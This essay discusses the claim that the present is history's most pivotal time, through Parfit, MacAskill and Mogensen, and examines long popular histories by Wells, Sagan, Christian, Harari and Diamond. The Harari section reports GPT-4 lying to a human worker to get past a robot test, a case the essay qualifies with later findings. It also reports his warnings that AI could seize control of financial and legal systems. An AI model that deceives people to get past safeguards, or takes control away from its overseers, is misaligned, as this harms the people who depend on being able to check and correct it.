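# Long histories of humanity and the claim that we live at a pivotal time

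## What does it mean to call the present pivotal?

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that the present is the most influential time there will ever be. The name comes from a phrase used by the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017). Philosophers and forecasters have since defended versions of the claim with arguments about economic growth, the danger of human extinction, and the chance that one generation could determine the course of all later ones. Others think the hypothesis very unlikely. Popular history brings a similar idea to a far larger public. Books that tell the whole human past as one story, from H. G. Wells's *The Outline of History* to Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*, tend to end in the present, with new technology forcing humanity to make a decisive choice.

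Whether we live at a pivotal time depends a good deal on what "pivotal" means. People who use the word (or "critical", or "decisive") often mean several things at once, as Parfit did.

### Parfit's statements

Parfit first made the claim in passing in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he called the part of moral theory that deals with future generations the most important part because "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". The wording that caught on comes from *On What Matters* (2011): "We live during the hinge of history." Parfit added that the world had never changed so fast, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. He thought humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if it acted wisely over the next few centuries, and that its descendants could then spread through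 the galaxy.

In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, a debating society, Parfit extended the claim from human history to the history of the universe. He thought it fairly likely that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings. If so, only humans could give rise to a civilisation that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and they could also waste that chance. His last version of the claim is narrower. In *On What Matters, Volume Three*, Parfit (2017) writes that what now matters most is how people respond to the risks to humanity's survival.

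Parfit gives very little argument for the claim. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill (2020) remarks that Parfit's written work simply asserts it while discussing other things. The one argument MacAskill finds, in the talk, is that a large asteroid or some other disaster could end a species that lives on a single planet, so the time before humans settle other planets is the most dangerous. The 2017 book makes the same point in one sentence. Even if the argument is right, it only separates the time before settlement from the time after. It gives no reason to think the twenty-first century is more critical than the twenty-fifth, and MacAskill thinks humans may well stay mostly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years.

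### Speed, danger, lasting effect, leverage

Parfit's 2011 paragraph moves from the speed of change to the power of technology, then to danger, then to decisiveness, as if each led to the next. Popular accounts do the same. History News Network's 2020 article *Are We Living at the "Hinge of History"?* traces the idea that people alive today are uniquely influential to Parfit's lines about how fast the world is changing.

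Calling the present pivotal can mean at least four things, any of which can be true while the others are false. It can mean that the world is changing faster now than at any other time, or that humanity is more likely to suffer a disaster now than earlier or later. It can also mean that what happens now will shape the rest of history more than what happens at any other time. Finally, it can mean that someone who wants to do good can do more of it now, with the same money or effort, than at any other time.

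A period can have lasting effects without rapid change. Economic and technical change was slow by modern standards in the Axial age, the centuries in the first millennium BC that gave rise to several of today's major religions, yet its effects are still with us. The relation between speed and leverage is less clear, and MacAskill gives an argument on each side. When technology moves quickly, a society goes through more inventions per decade and is more likely to find one that decides its future, which gives the people living then something important to influence. But long projects do best in a stable world. Nobody can plan well for two centuries ahead when they can only guess at the technology of the next two decades, so a patient philanthropist might have achieved more in a period of slower change.

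People who call the present pivotal often mean that it is dangerous. Philosophers usually widen this danger to existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would count, even if it killed nobody. The best-known description of such a present is the astronomer Carl Sagan's "time of perils", in which existential risk is unusually high and will later fall. But high risk does not by itself give anyone leverage. If astronomers found a huge asteroid due to strike next month and nobody could deflect it, the danger would be extreme, but we could do nothing useful about it. As MacAskill says, a risk that nobody could reduce would be of historical interest only. The risk may also be high now and higher still in two hundred years, in which case the better time to fight it may be then.

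There can also be leverage without danger. The campaign that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s did an enormous amount of good for its cost, though smallpox did not threaten the survival of the species. MacAskill uses this example too, but doubts that anyone could have identified it beforehand as such a good opportunity. A more speculative example comes from his earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). Suppose that governments one day auction off other solar systems, and that most bidders care little about returns that are centuries away. Humanity might be quite safe by then, yet someone who did care about those returns could buy a large share of future resources cheaply, much as the United States paid France $15 million for land that now makes up 23.3 per cent of its territory.

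The difference between lasting effect and leverage is the easiest to miss. A century can be full of momentous events and still give each person little influence over them. MacAskill observes in the post that the twentieth century may have had a greater lasting effect than the seventeenth, but only about a fifth as many people were alive in the seventeenth, so one well-meaning person could perhaps have done more then. A person can also have leverage without having any effect. Someone in 1910 who knew what Adolf Hitler would go on to do, and passed up a chance to talk him out of politics, would have had enormous leverage but changed nothing.

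Even "lasting effect" can mean more than one thing. The forum post *A Toy Model of Hingeyness* represents history as a branching tree in which each year has some value and leads to one of two possible next years. In its first example, the opening year is worth 1 and the total over three years can range from 4 to 11. If the first choice leads to a year worth 3, totals from 4 to 10 remain possible; if it leads to a year worth 2, only 10 or 11 remain. No later choice can have a wider range of possible outcomes than the first, because every path open later was already open at the start. By that measure, the hinge of history is at its beginning, and the present could never be more pivotal than the past. The post therefore distinguishes the width of the range from how much a given decision narrows it, and from how sharply the odds divide between very good and very bad outcomes.

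A reader's comment below the post shows why the range of outcomes still possible is a poor guide to how much control a person has. Eleven people take turns playing a 1 or a 0, each seeing the earlier moves, and everyone wins a prize if the number of 1s is odd. Every outcome is still possible when the first player moves, but she has no say in the result because the eleventh player can always make the count odd or even. She therefore has no leverage, which depends on how much a person's own choice changes what can be expected to follow.

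### Influentialness

MacAskill's definition is meant to capture leverage. He approaches the question as a longtermist, someone who holds that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. He calls longtermism and the hinge hypothesis "very different claims". A longtermist can think the present is quite ordinary and save money for a better moment. Someone else might agree that this century will shape the next million years and still believe that obligations to the living come first.

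MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, rather than investing it. "Expected" means weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives counts as saving ten. He counts only direct spending because money invested early can grow and be spent later, which would make early times look influential merely for being early. He fixes the unit so that the measure reflects what each person can achieve, not how much happens in total. In the 2019 post, he imagined that you could give one extra unit to a longtermist living at either of two times, who must spend it on direct work. The more influential time is the one you would choose. He suggested a megajoule of usable energy as a unit that would make sense in any era, which might be grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in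 the future.

The definition depends on knowledge as well as opportunity, and this is where it differs most from everyday talk of turning points. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the whole future of humanity but could not have known it. He calls the moment pivotal but not influential, because the hunter-gatherer had no way of turning resources into expected good. In his milder example, you have a 60 per cent chance of spending a sum well and a later person would have an 80 per cent chance. If the value at stake is the same, the sum does a third more expected good in the later person's hands. So a time with worse opportunities can still be more influential if the people in it understand more.

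People alive at the same time also differ in their opportunities to influence the long-run future. A farmer in a remote part of the Central African Republic has no access to whatever opportunities there may be to safeguard that future, even if he lives at an influential time. Strictly, then, influentialness is a property of a person at a time, and the "we" in "we live at the hinge of history" may include fairly few people.

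Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds two weaknesses in the definition. The first concerns whose probabilities it uses. MacAskill says it uses ours, but by our probabilities the hunter-gatherer could have done a vast amount of expected good, even though he had no idea that he could. Mogensen suggests we imagine that the person in the past had tried to do the most good, then use that person's beliefs to work out which act he would have chosen and our beliefs to evaluate it. This seems to give MacAskill what he wants.

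The distinction between spending and investing is harder to fix. MacAskill counts time spent persuading people to adopt impartial altruism (helping others regardless of where or when they live) as investment. Yet he allows that someone in 1600 may have had real influence by shaping the values of the day through religious institutions. Mogensen sees no strict contradiction between these judgments, but also no principle that explains why the two cases differ. The classification matters because if spreading values is investment, most of what made the Axial age look influential no longer counts.

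### How long is "now", and compared with what?

Parfit always spoke of "the next few centuries". MacAskill's 2019 post uses a century as the unit, and his later chapter is about "we today", meaning people now living. The shorter the period, the stronger the claim. Suppose the decisive moment falls somewhere in the next three hundred years and we have no evidence about when. Parfit is then right, but the chance that it falls in the present decade is one in thirty. MacAskill has a practical reason for using the narrow version, because someone deciding whether to give money away now needs to know whether this lifetime is special, and a decisive moment in 2250 would be a reason to save. But evidence for Parfit's claim is not necessarily evidence for MacAskill's, and it is easy to switch between the two during an argument.

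The choice of which times to compare the present with matters as much as the span. One version of the claim says that the present is more influential than any earlier time. Mogensen notes that this is beside the point for someone choosing between spending and saving, since nobody can send money to the past. The past matters to that choice only as evidence about the future. Another version says that the present is more influential than any time in the next thousand years, a period MacAskill picks because it is roughly as far ahead as anyone could hope to pass resources on. The strongest version says that the present is more influential than any other time, past or future. If the founders of the world religions had more influence than anyone before or since, that version is false, but the thousand-year version could still be true.

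MacAskill formally states the bold claim that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. Mogensen objects that this makes humanity's survival part of the claim. Anyone who knew it was true would know that extinction was not coming soon and would have no reason to hurry to prevent it, whereas for Parfit the hinge is the time when survival is in doubt. MacAskill does say that Parfit would endorse the conditional claim that if civilisation gets through the next few centuries, people alive today will turn out to have been among the most influential. That is the fairer reading of Parfit, and it leaves open whether humanity will survive.

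The debate over how much evidence each version needs uses three terms from probability. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. Suppose that on a given night one house in 1,000 is on fire, and that smoke alarms go off in 99 per cent of burning houses and 1 per cent of the rest. A ringing alarm has a Bayes factor of 99, which is strong evidence, but the probability of a fire given the alarm is still only about 9 per cent because fires are so rare.

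MacAskill's main argument against the hinge hypothesis is that its prior probability is extremely low, though how low depends on how many centuries are being compared. If every century starts with an equal chance of being the most influential (not everyone accepts that it should), the present century has a one-in-ten chance of being the most influential of the next thousand years. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and if people last that long, the chance of this century being the most influential of them all is about one in ten million. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 99 would raise the probability of the thousand-year claim from 10 per cent to about 92 per cent, but that of the billion-year claim to only roughly one in 100,000.

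## How do histories of the whole species lead up to the present?

Anyone writing a long history of humanity, whether it starts with the first people or with the Big Bang, has to fit an enormous span of time into a few hundred pages. For the last century most writers have done this in much the same way, including Jared Diamond, Yuval Noah Harari and Luke Kemp in recent decades. They treat humanity as a single protagonist, compress time until a reader can take it in at a glance, and pick out a few turning points. They end in the present with something important undecided, which they ask the reader to help decide. The dates can all be accurate, but this form makes the present look decisive whatever the dates are, so part of that impression comes from the form rather than from evidence.

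### Wells and the race with catastrophe

H. G. Wells (1866–1946) was already a famous novelist when he wrote *The Outline of History*, just after the First World War. He published it in parts from November 1919, and in *The New Teaching of History* (1921) he put the number of buyers at more than 200,000. The book runs from the origin of the Earth to the war.

Wells meant the book as a remedy for war. According to a University of Illinois Library note on its copy, he thought that the idea of the nation state caused wars, and that people who learned of their common evolutionary origin would come to see nationhood as a fiction. Wells wrote that history lessons should make children realise that they are actors in a drama that began long before they were born. In *Historians Reconsidered*, Dawson called the *Outline* "a kind of enormous pamphlet", which is fair because its last chapter is a political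 programme.

In *The Outline of History*, Wells argued that people had spent ten thousand years combining into larger and larger political units, from the family tribe to states the size of the United States, and that better communications had made each increase possible. He thought that a republic as large as the American one could not have existed before the printing press and the railway, and that the telegraph and the aeroplane now required something larger still. He also listed needs that no state could meet alone, such as controlling disease among people who travel, setting minimum labour standards and managing the airways. He thought all this pointed to a "Federal World State". A trend towards larger states is weak evidence that they will one day merge into one, but Wells also argued that war had become so destructive that people must either unite or "perish by their own inventions".

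The best-known sentence in the *Outline* comes near the end: "Human history becomes more and more a race between education and catastrophe." It is more hopeful in context than on its own, where it sounds like a warning about a very close contest. Wells has just admitted that long periods of conflict may come before the world state, but he goes on to say that the world progresses and will progress. Earlier in the chapter he says that his belief in reason compels him to reject the possibility that humanity will destroy itself. He leaves open whether unity will take one generation or many, so he does not quite claim that his own generation would settle the matter.

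He also meant "education" literally. He thought the essential task was to give people everywhere a common interpretation of history, and his book offered one. He had little faith in the new League of Nations because it was a league of governments that deferred to national sovereignty. He suspected that a closer union would replace it, as the United States Constitution had replaced the Articles of Confederation. In the book's last sentence, life spreads from a united Earth to the stars, much as Parfit hoped some ninety years later.

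Wells was gloomier a year after the *Outline* appeared as a book. In *The Salvaging of Civilization*, Wells (1921) placed his own time among the phases "which become cardinal in history", and this time he gave a mechanism. Until a couple of centuries earlier, societies had run on human and animal muscle, with a little wind and water power. Steam, coal, cast steel and modern explosives then gave people far more energy, which they could also use against one another. Wells compares earlier wars to fights in a nursery, where the children could hurt each other only as much as their strength allowed. In his comparison, through science, the children now have poisoned razor blades and bombs, and humanity has no nurse to step in.

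He considers the objection that the war had left every country too exhausted to fight another on the same scale. He replies that this would be true only while they stayed poor and disordered. Once they recovered, they would fight another such war with better weapons. Either people set up a world government with its own army, navy and air force, he thinks, or civilisation will decline until it has lost its science and industry. The species may then die out, perhaps from a disease carried by rats or insects.

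This argument is much closer to modern arguments about existential risk than anything in the *Outline*, but it gives no reason to single out the 1920s. Wells says that the growth of human power may not have reached its climax. If it hasn't, his argument applies more strongly to every later decade in which people have stronger weapons and still no common government.

### A year for the universe, a year for the species

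Most readers cannot picture a billion years, so Carl Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a single year. In his Cosmic Calendar, which he presented in *The Dragons of Eden* (1977) and the television series *Cosmos* (1980), the Big Bang occurs at the first moment of 1 January and the present is midnight on 31 December.

If the universe is 13.8 billion years old, each day of the calendar stands for about 38 million years and each second for about 440 years. The Earth forms at the beginning of September. If *Homo sapiens* is 300,000 years old, our species appears about eleven and a half minutes before midnight. Farming begins with 27 seconds left, and the 200 years of industry take up less than half a second.

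The same can be done for our species alone. With 300,000 years shrunk to one year, a day stands for about 820 years. Everyone lives by hunting and gathering until 17 December. On New Year's Eve, Columbus reaches the Caribbean at about 8:30 a.m., Wells publishes the *Outline* at about 9 p.m., and the 200 years of industry fill the last six hours.

So the 200 years of the industrial age last half a second on one calendar and a whole evening on the other, because the second calendar covers a span 46,000 times shorter. How brief a period looks depends on the total span the author chooses.

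The author also chooses where the year ends. A first-century Roman who knew the same dates could have put himself at midnight too, with the whole history of Rome in the last two seconds. A calendar that stops at the present leaves out the future, and including it would give a very different impression. Nobody knows how long humanity will last, but suppose it survives for the billion years or so that the Earth should stay habitable, and that the year runs from the first *Homo sapiens* to the end of that time. It would now be about 2:40 a.m. on 1 January.

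These calendars do help show how unusual rapid change is. David Christian notes in *What is Big History?* that most historians now study the last 500 years, and can easily come to think of rapid change as normal. For most of the last 200,000 years, change was too slow for anyone to notice within a few generations. Someone who had studied only the last day of the species' year could not know how unusual that day was. This is a good argument that the present is unusually fast, but not that it has unusual leverage.

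### Christian's thresholds

Christian trained as a historian of Russia and founded Big History, a school whose members tell cosmic, biological and human history as one sequence of rising complexity. He began teaching it in 1989. Wells had attempted something similar, but he relied on written records and could not firmly date anything before the first Olympic Games in 776 BC. From the 1950s, scientists could date rocks and remains by the decay of radioactive atoms in them. In 1953 Clair Patterson used this method on meteorites to show that the Earth is about 4.56 billion years old. Christian credits such techniques with making a properly dated universal history possible.

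Christian divides the sequence at what he calls thresholds, points at which something more complex appears. *Thresholds of Increasing Complexity in Big History* (Spier, 2022) traces the origin of the idea. Christian did not use it in his book *Maps of Time* (2004), but introduced it a few years later in an audio course. Bill Gates listened to the course and went on to fund a free online syllabus for schools, which Christian launched in March 2011 with a talk at the TED conference. The talk, *The history of our world in 18 minutes* (Christian, 2011), covers the Big Bang to the internet in eight thresholds, while his book *Origin Story* (2018) has nine.

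| Threshold | TED talk, 2011 | *Origin Story*, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Big Bang | The Big Bang |
| 2 | The first stars | The first stars |
| 3 | New chemical elements | Heavy elements, made in large stars |
| 4 | The Earth and the solar system | The solar system |
| 5 | Life on Earth | Life on Earth |
| 6 | Our species | *Homo sapiens* |
| 7 | Agriculture | Agriculture |
| 8 | The Modern Revolution | The Anthropocene |
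| 9 | – | A sustainable world order? |

The first seven thresholds are almost the same in both lists. The eighth changes from the Modern Revolution to the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch in which human activity shapes the whole planet. Christian dates its emergence to the twentieth century, but the timeline in the same book also labels threshold 8 the fossil fuel revolution, which began well before then. The discrepancy is trivial on a scale of 13.8 billion years, but it matters a good deal for judging whether people alive today are living at the turning point.

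Unlike the other eight, the ninth threshold has not happened. It is a sustainable world order, which Christian hopes for and marks with a question mark. Including it places his readers between the eighth threshold and the ninth, and whether the ninth ever comes depends on what people do next. Wells left his readers in much the same position in 1920, with the world state as the next chapter. Christian ends the TED talk similarly, warning that nuclear weapons are still armed and that burning fossil fuels at the current rate could upset the conditions in which civilisations have flourished for 10,000 years. He then says that our ability to learn collectively gives us the means to respond.

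Fred Spier, who taught Big History in Amsterdam and worked closely with Christian in the 1990s, thinks that Big Historians should abandon thresholds. His main complaint is that nobody has said what qualifies as one. The list has nothing between the first life and the first humans, almost four billion years in which living things began to capture sunlight, developed complex bodies and moved onto land. Within human history it omits the control of fire and the rise of states, which Christian has called a "mini threshold". The thresholds also narrow in scope without explanation, from the universe (the first three) to one solar system (the fourth), one planet (the fifth) and a single species (the last few).

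Spier notes that human history, even if it began seven million years ago, covers only 0.175 per cent of the history of life and about 0.05 per cent of the history of the universe. Yet he says it contains four of the eight thresholds, although his own lists include only three. On either count, thresholds cluster towards the present. Some of this clustering reflects real acceleration, as Spier agrees, and some reflects the interests of the people who drew up the list. Some forecasters have fitted curves to such lists to find the date of a coming "singularity". Anyone who does this needs to know how much of the clustering comes from each cause.

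The thresholds on Christian's list also mark only increases in complexity. Spier suggested in 2010 that Big Historians should study "collective forgetting" alongside collective learning, because complexity declines and disappears too. Humans, for example, have been simplifying the living world for about 12,000 years. The relapse into barbarism that Wells feared would be a loss of complexity, so it has no place on Christian's list, where the only future event is a good one.

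### The vote on the Anthropocene

When Christian chose the Anthropocene as his eighth threshold, geologists were still deciding whether to formally recognize it as an epoch. On their time scale we live in the Holocene, which began 11,700 years ago with the last great retreat of the glaciers. A working group formed in 2009 spent almost fifteen years on a proposal to end the Holocene around 1950, when fallout from nuclear tests spread across the world. A new epoch needs a reference site where the boundary is clear, and the group chose Crawford Lake in Ontario because its mud preserves a detailed record of chemical change.

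The proposal needed the approval of three committees in turn and failed at the first. Zhong (2024), in *Are We in the 'Anthropocene,' the Human Age?*, published in *The New York Times*, reported 12 votes against, 4 in favour and 2 abstentions. The rules require 60 per cent in favour. Members of the working group challenged the vote, citing procedural irregularities and a lack of scientific counter-arguments, according to the Vienna Anthropocene Network's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision*. The parent body, the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS), nonetheless confirmed the rejection on 20 March 2024. Its statement (IUGS 2024) said that the word would remain "an invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system".

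The Anthropocene is not a formal epoch, and the Holocene continues. Supporters can propose the new epoch again, but they would have to restart the whole process. Erle Ellis, an environmental scientist who opposed the proposal, told Zhong that the decision was a narrow technical matter and had nothing to do with the evidence that people are changing the planet. Several opponents thought that a start date in the 1950s made human impact look too small. Jan Piotrowski, a geologist on the committee, asked about the beginning of farming, the Industrial Revolution and the colonisation of the Americas and Australia, which all came earlier.

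He and others would rather call the Anthropocene an "event". Geologists use that word for some of the largest changes in the Earth's history, including mass extinctions and the first build-up of oxygen in the air, and an event need not begin everywhere at once. If they are right, human transformation of the Earth is a process thousands of years long, and there is no sharp line between people born after 1950 and their ancestors. That makes it harder to use geology as evidence that this lifetime is special. Christian could still keep his threshold, since he never made it depend on formal approval. He cites a group of palaeontologists who count the Anthropocene among the three greatest changes in the history of the biosphere, with the origins of life and of multicellular life. But the size of a change doesn't show how much influence the people living through it have over the future.

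### Hesketh's critique and the Big Historians' defence

Ian Hesketh, a historian at the University of Queensland, has doubts about Big History as a form. Hesketh (2014), in *The Story of Big History*, describes it as an attempt to unite the sciences and the humanities in one elegant story of the universe. Hesketh (2023), in *A History of Big History*, compares it with two older forms, universal history and what scholars call the evolutionary epic, in which matter, life and humanity all develop within a single plot. He has written elsewhere about a Victorian example, Winwood Reade's *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872). An epic needs a hero and a direction, and readers expect it to have a moral. The author has to choose the hero, because rocks and fossils can date the events but don't determine whom the story is about.

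Hesketh's most interesting criticism, made in his 2021 essay *What Big History Misses* (excerpted on the history website Bunk), is that Big History treats humans as little more than carriers of energy. Many Big Historians explain complexity by energy, because a star, an animal or a city lasts only while energy keeps flowing through it. They explain farming, for instance, by new technology, a growing population and a warmer climate, as if it were more or less bound to happen. In fact the change was slow and often violent, and some people resisted it. Wars, empires and religions get little attention unless they relate to a threshold or to energy. Yet Big Historians end by asking readers to accept some responsibility for the future of life.

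This is a problem for the ending, because a reader who has learned that climate and crowding brought about the seventh threshold has no obvious reason to think that the ninth will depend on anyone's decision. Spiked's *'Big History'*, a polemic, similarly accuses Big Historians of turning mankind into a "passive voyeur".

Christian had already defended Big History in general terms. He agrees that it is a story shaped by its tellers, but he thinks that this is true of all history and does not make it false. He compares it to a world map, which can be accurate even though it leaves out nearly everything on local maps. In *The Trajectory of Human History*, he argues that research in many disciplines reveals a clear shape in the history of the species. Spier reports that his colleagues usually told him the choice of thresholds was arbitrary but worked well in the classroom. Their usefulness in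 teaching may be a good enough reason to teach them, but if the choice is arbitrary, their number and spacing are not discoveries about the past.

Christian is open about his moral purpose. As far as anyone knows, every human community has had an origin story that told its members where they belonged, and he thinks the loss of such stories in modern times left many people adrift. He offers Big History as the first origin story for all of humanity. He quotes Wells on the need for common historical ideas, and adds that in a world with nuclear weapons, a sense of what all humans share is increasingly a matter of self-preservation. He may be right, but a story can help people cooperate and still be wrong about which past moments were decisive, or whether the present is one of them.

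Christian's best answer to the complaint about passive humans is collective learning, his term for people's ability to share knowledge so precisely that it builds up from one generation to the next. He believes that it drives human history as natural selection drives the history of life. This gives people a more active role than carrying energy. But nobody seems to direct collective learning in his account, just as nobody directs natural selection. Millions of people add to the common stock of knowledge without deciding where it will lead, and the account still leaves out the power struggles that Hesketh finds lacking.

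Christian's strongest statement about the present is that the near future has never before depended so much on the decisions, insights and whims of a single species. This is hard to dispute, since no earlier species had nuclear weapons or could knowingly change the climate. But the statement compares the present only with the past. If humanity survives, just as much may depend on human decisions in 2300.

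## Where do popular histories say the danger in technology comes from?

Christian says the near future depends on human decisions, but he gives little reason to expect bad ones. Other popular writers do give reasons, and they disagree. Yuval Noah Harari thinks people built their power on shared stories, which machines can now write. Jared Diamond and Ronald Wright think societies tend to use up the resources they depend on. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks useful inventions spread whatever anyone does to stop them. Luke Kemp blames the small groups that have ruled most people since the first states. All of them draw their explanations from the past, and specialists dispute much of that history, so it matters whether each warning would still hold if the history were wrong.

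### Harari: stories, and machines that can write them

Harari specialized in medieval military history before he wrote *Sapiens*. The book appeared in Hebrew in 2011 and in English in 2014, and has sold more than 25 million copies. He argues that a fairly unimpressive African ape came to dominate the planet through cooperation. Chimpanzees cooperate only with animals they know, and people can keep track of perhaps 150 others through gossip. Larger groups hold together only if strangers believe in the same things, such as a god, a currency or a nation. Harari calls these fictions, or "intersubjective" realities, because they exist only as long as many people believe in them. For example, a banknote buys bread because the baker expects other people to accept it.

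Harari thinks human power has grown much faster than human wisdom, because a story can unite millions of people without being true or doing them any good. (Toby Ord builds *The Precipice* around a similar gap.) *Sapiens* ends by describing humans as gods who don't know what they want. In the sequel, *Homo Deus*, they use their powers to pursue immortality and happiness, and gradually hand their decisions to algorithms that predict their wants and choices better than they can.

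*Nexus* (2024) retells the same history as a history of information networks. In the IMF's *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (2024), an interview about the book, Harari says that most information is fiction, fantasy or delusion, because finding the truth takes a lot of resources. Societies differ in how well they correct their mistakes. Voters can remove a government and scientists can repeat an experiment, but a totalitarian ruler who puts order first has little interest in admitting an error.

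In all these networks, people made the decisions. Harari points out in *Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new holy book. An atom bomb could not choose its target either. He thinks AI is the first technology that can make decisions and create ideas by itself, so he calls it an agent and not a tool. Australian Book Review's *Out of the loop* (2024) lists some of his examples, including the program that beat the world's Go champion with a strategy nobody had seen before. Another is an Iranian surveillance system that identifies women in cars without a headscarf and texts them a warning within seconds, before any official has looked at the case. Harari wants new institutions in which people and computers together check that such systems are safe and fair.

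Since *Nexus*, Harari has talked less about machines that attack people and more about machines that run things. In a 2025 interview with *WIRED*, he described it as a paradox that the leaders of AI companies say they must hurry because they can't trust their human rivals, yet expect to trust the superintelligent machines they are building. At Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, he predicted that AI would soon dominate everything people do with words, including law, literature and religion.

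By October 2026, Harari was describing his greatest fear as "collective dementia", in which people no longer understand the systems that govern their lives. Business Today's *Sapiens author warns* reports that he told an interviewer humans evolved in the forest and find offices alien, whereas AIs are "bureaucratic natives". An AI can process all of a bank's transactions, which no clerk could remember, and might then design financial and legal systems too complicated for any human to follow. Harari compares people in such a world to cows, whose lives depend on bond markets that they don't know exist. Most people already understand very little of the financial system, and he fears that one day nobody will, including its regulators.

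He repeated the comparison with cows in a conversation with Suleyman, which The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026) published in November. The Romanian report *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI* gives his timescale in that conversation as five, ten or twenty years. According to Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*, he made a bolder prediction to *The Economist* that AIs would take control within ten years, but immediately added that this was not inevitable.

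Harari's clearest statement about the importance of the present comes from a public event in London on 5 October 2026. In the extract in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he calls this potentially the most important moment in the evolution of life as well as in human history, because people are creating something that isn't organic and may become more intelligent than they are. Asked how long they have to act, he said that nobody has any idea, which is hard to reconcile with a figure of ten years. He would keep using existing AI in medicine and transport but stop the race to superintelligence. His main reason is that no less intelligent being has ever controlled a more intelligent one, and he gives the example that chickens don't control humans. The example is weak, since chickens didn't design humans, and many managers control people cleverer than themselves. But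 his warning is justified even if the rule has exceptions, as long as there is a fair chance that people will lose control and be unable to regain it.

### Does Harari need the cognitive revolution?

Experts object most to the beginning of Harari's story. He holds that about 70,000 years ago a change in the human brain, probably from a chance mutation, gave people a new kind of language and let them talk about things that don't exist. He calls this the cognitive revolution. Nobody has identified the mutation. The New Zealand Listener's *Yuval Noah Harari’s Nexus is poorly reasoned, pompous, deliberately provocative blather* (2024) says experts harshly criticized him for insisting on it without evidence. It quotes the geneticist Adam Rutherford as saying he knew of no other book on which experts and the public disagreed so sharply.

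The archaeological case against a sudden revolution is older than *Sapiens*. In *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks reviewed the African evidence for behaviours that archaeologists consider modern, such as making blades, grinding pigment and moving materials over long distances. They found that these behaviours appeared one by one, in different places and over a long period, some of them more than 200,000 years ago. A few archaeologists have defended a late genetic change. The best known, Richard Klein, dates it closer to 50,000 years ago, but his view has lost support as archaeologists have found older evidence.

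Reason's *Book Review* (2022) describes another dispute, about what came next. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow reject the familiar story that people lived in tiny egalitarian bands until farming and cities brought rulers, a story they find in both Harari and Diamond. They read the evidence as showing that early cities did not automatically produce kings or bureaucrats.

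Harari's warning about AI survives both objections. However people first became able to share beliefs, banks and courts now depend on shared beliefs and written records, and a machine that is good with words and records could take over much of the work of banks and courts. The warning depends more on his claim that stories are the main source of human power. The Listener's reviewer places *Sapiens* in a genre that the economist Michael Muthukrishna calls "The One Thing That Explains Everything". If human power also depends on energy, tools and armies, a machine could master language without controlling people, who could still switch off the electricity. Harari could reply that soldiers and engineers act on orders, which are made of words. That is a fair reply, but it depends on how today's institutions work and has little to do with the Stone Age.

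Reviewers of *Nexus* complained about the later history too. Publishers Weekly's 2024 review calls Harari's historical arguments vague and prone to circular logic. Australian Book Review praises the historical perspective but says he sometimes cherry-picks. The Listener rejects his claim that large-scale democracy was impossible for most of history, citing the Roman Republic as a counterexample. The example is fairly weak, because Roman citizens had to vote in person in Rome, so most who lived far away could not take part. Harari's point about communication seems right in this case.

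The complaints about Harari's treatment of AI are more serious because they bear directly on his warning. Publishers Weekly notes that he is sceptical when technology executives promise utopia but believes them when they predict disaster. Australian Book Review says that he leaves out technical progress in understanding AI systems and new proposals for controlling them. He cites GPT-4 as an example of an AI acting on its own, because it lied to a human worker to get past a website's test for robots. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell investigated the story in 2023 and found that the testers had given the model a good deal of help, including the suggestion to hire someone. GPT-4 wrote the lie but didn't come up with the whole scheme, so the episode is weak evidence that it acted independently, though it involved a 2023 model and may not reflect what later ones can do.

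Ferguson (2025), in *The Doom Nexus*, accuses Harari of shallow scholarship and suspects that readers bought *Sapiens* more for its doom-mongering than its history. He points out that *Sapiens* ended with a warning about the environment, while *Homo Deus* warned about information technology. This change is a reason to be careful with Harari's forecasts, but the later warning may still be right. Konch (2025), in *Review of "Nexus"*, is much friendlier and regards Harari as cautiously optimistic, since Harari thinks wise regulation could still work.

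### Diamond and Wright: living beyond the land

Diamond, an American geographer, and Wright, a Canadian writer, give an older explanation that doesn't depend on artificial intelligence. In *A Short History of Progress* (2004), Wright describes a "progress trap". Stone Age hunters made progress when they learned to kill two mammoths instead of one, but they made too much when they learned to drive a whole herd over a cliff, because they ate well for a while and then starved. Each step made sense when it was taken, and by the time the trouble was obvious, there were too many people to feed to go back. Wright thinks the farmers of ancient Sumer fell into the same trap, because irrigation left salt in their fields and their harvests eventually failed. He sees weapons the same way, since better explosives were useful until they became powerful enough to destroy the world.

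Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) is more systematic. He compares past societies on five factors: damage to their environment, changes in climate, hostile neighbours, the loss of trading partners, and how people responded to their problems. His most famous case is Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, which had no neighbours to fight or trade with, so the damage should be easier to see. In his telling, Polynesian settlers felled the island's palms to clear land, build canoes and move their statues. Without trees, they could no longer build boats to fish offshore, and the soil washed away. The islanders went hungry and fought one another, and their numbers fell from perhaps 15,000 or more to a fraction of that before the first Europeans arrived in 1722.

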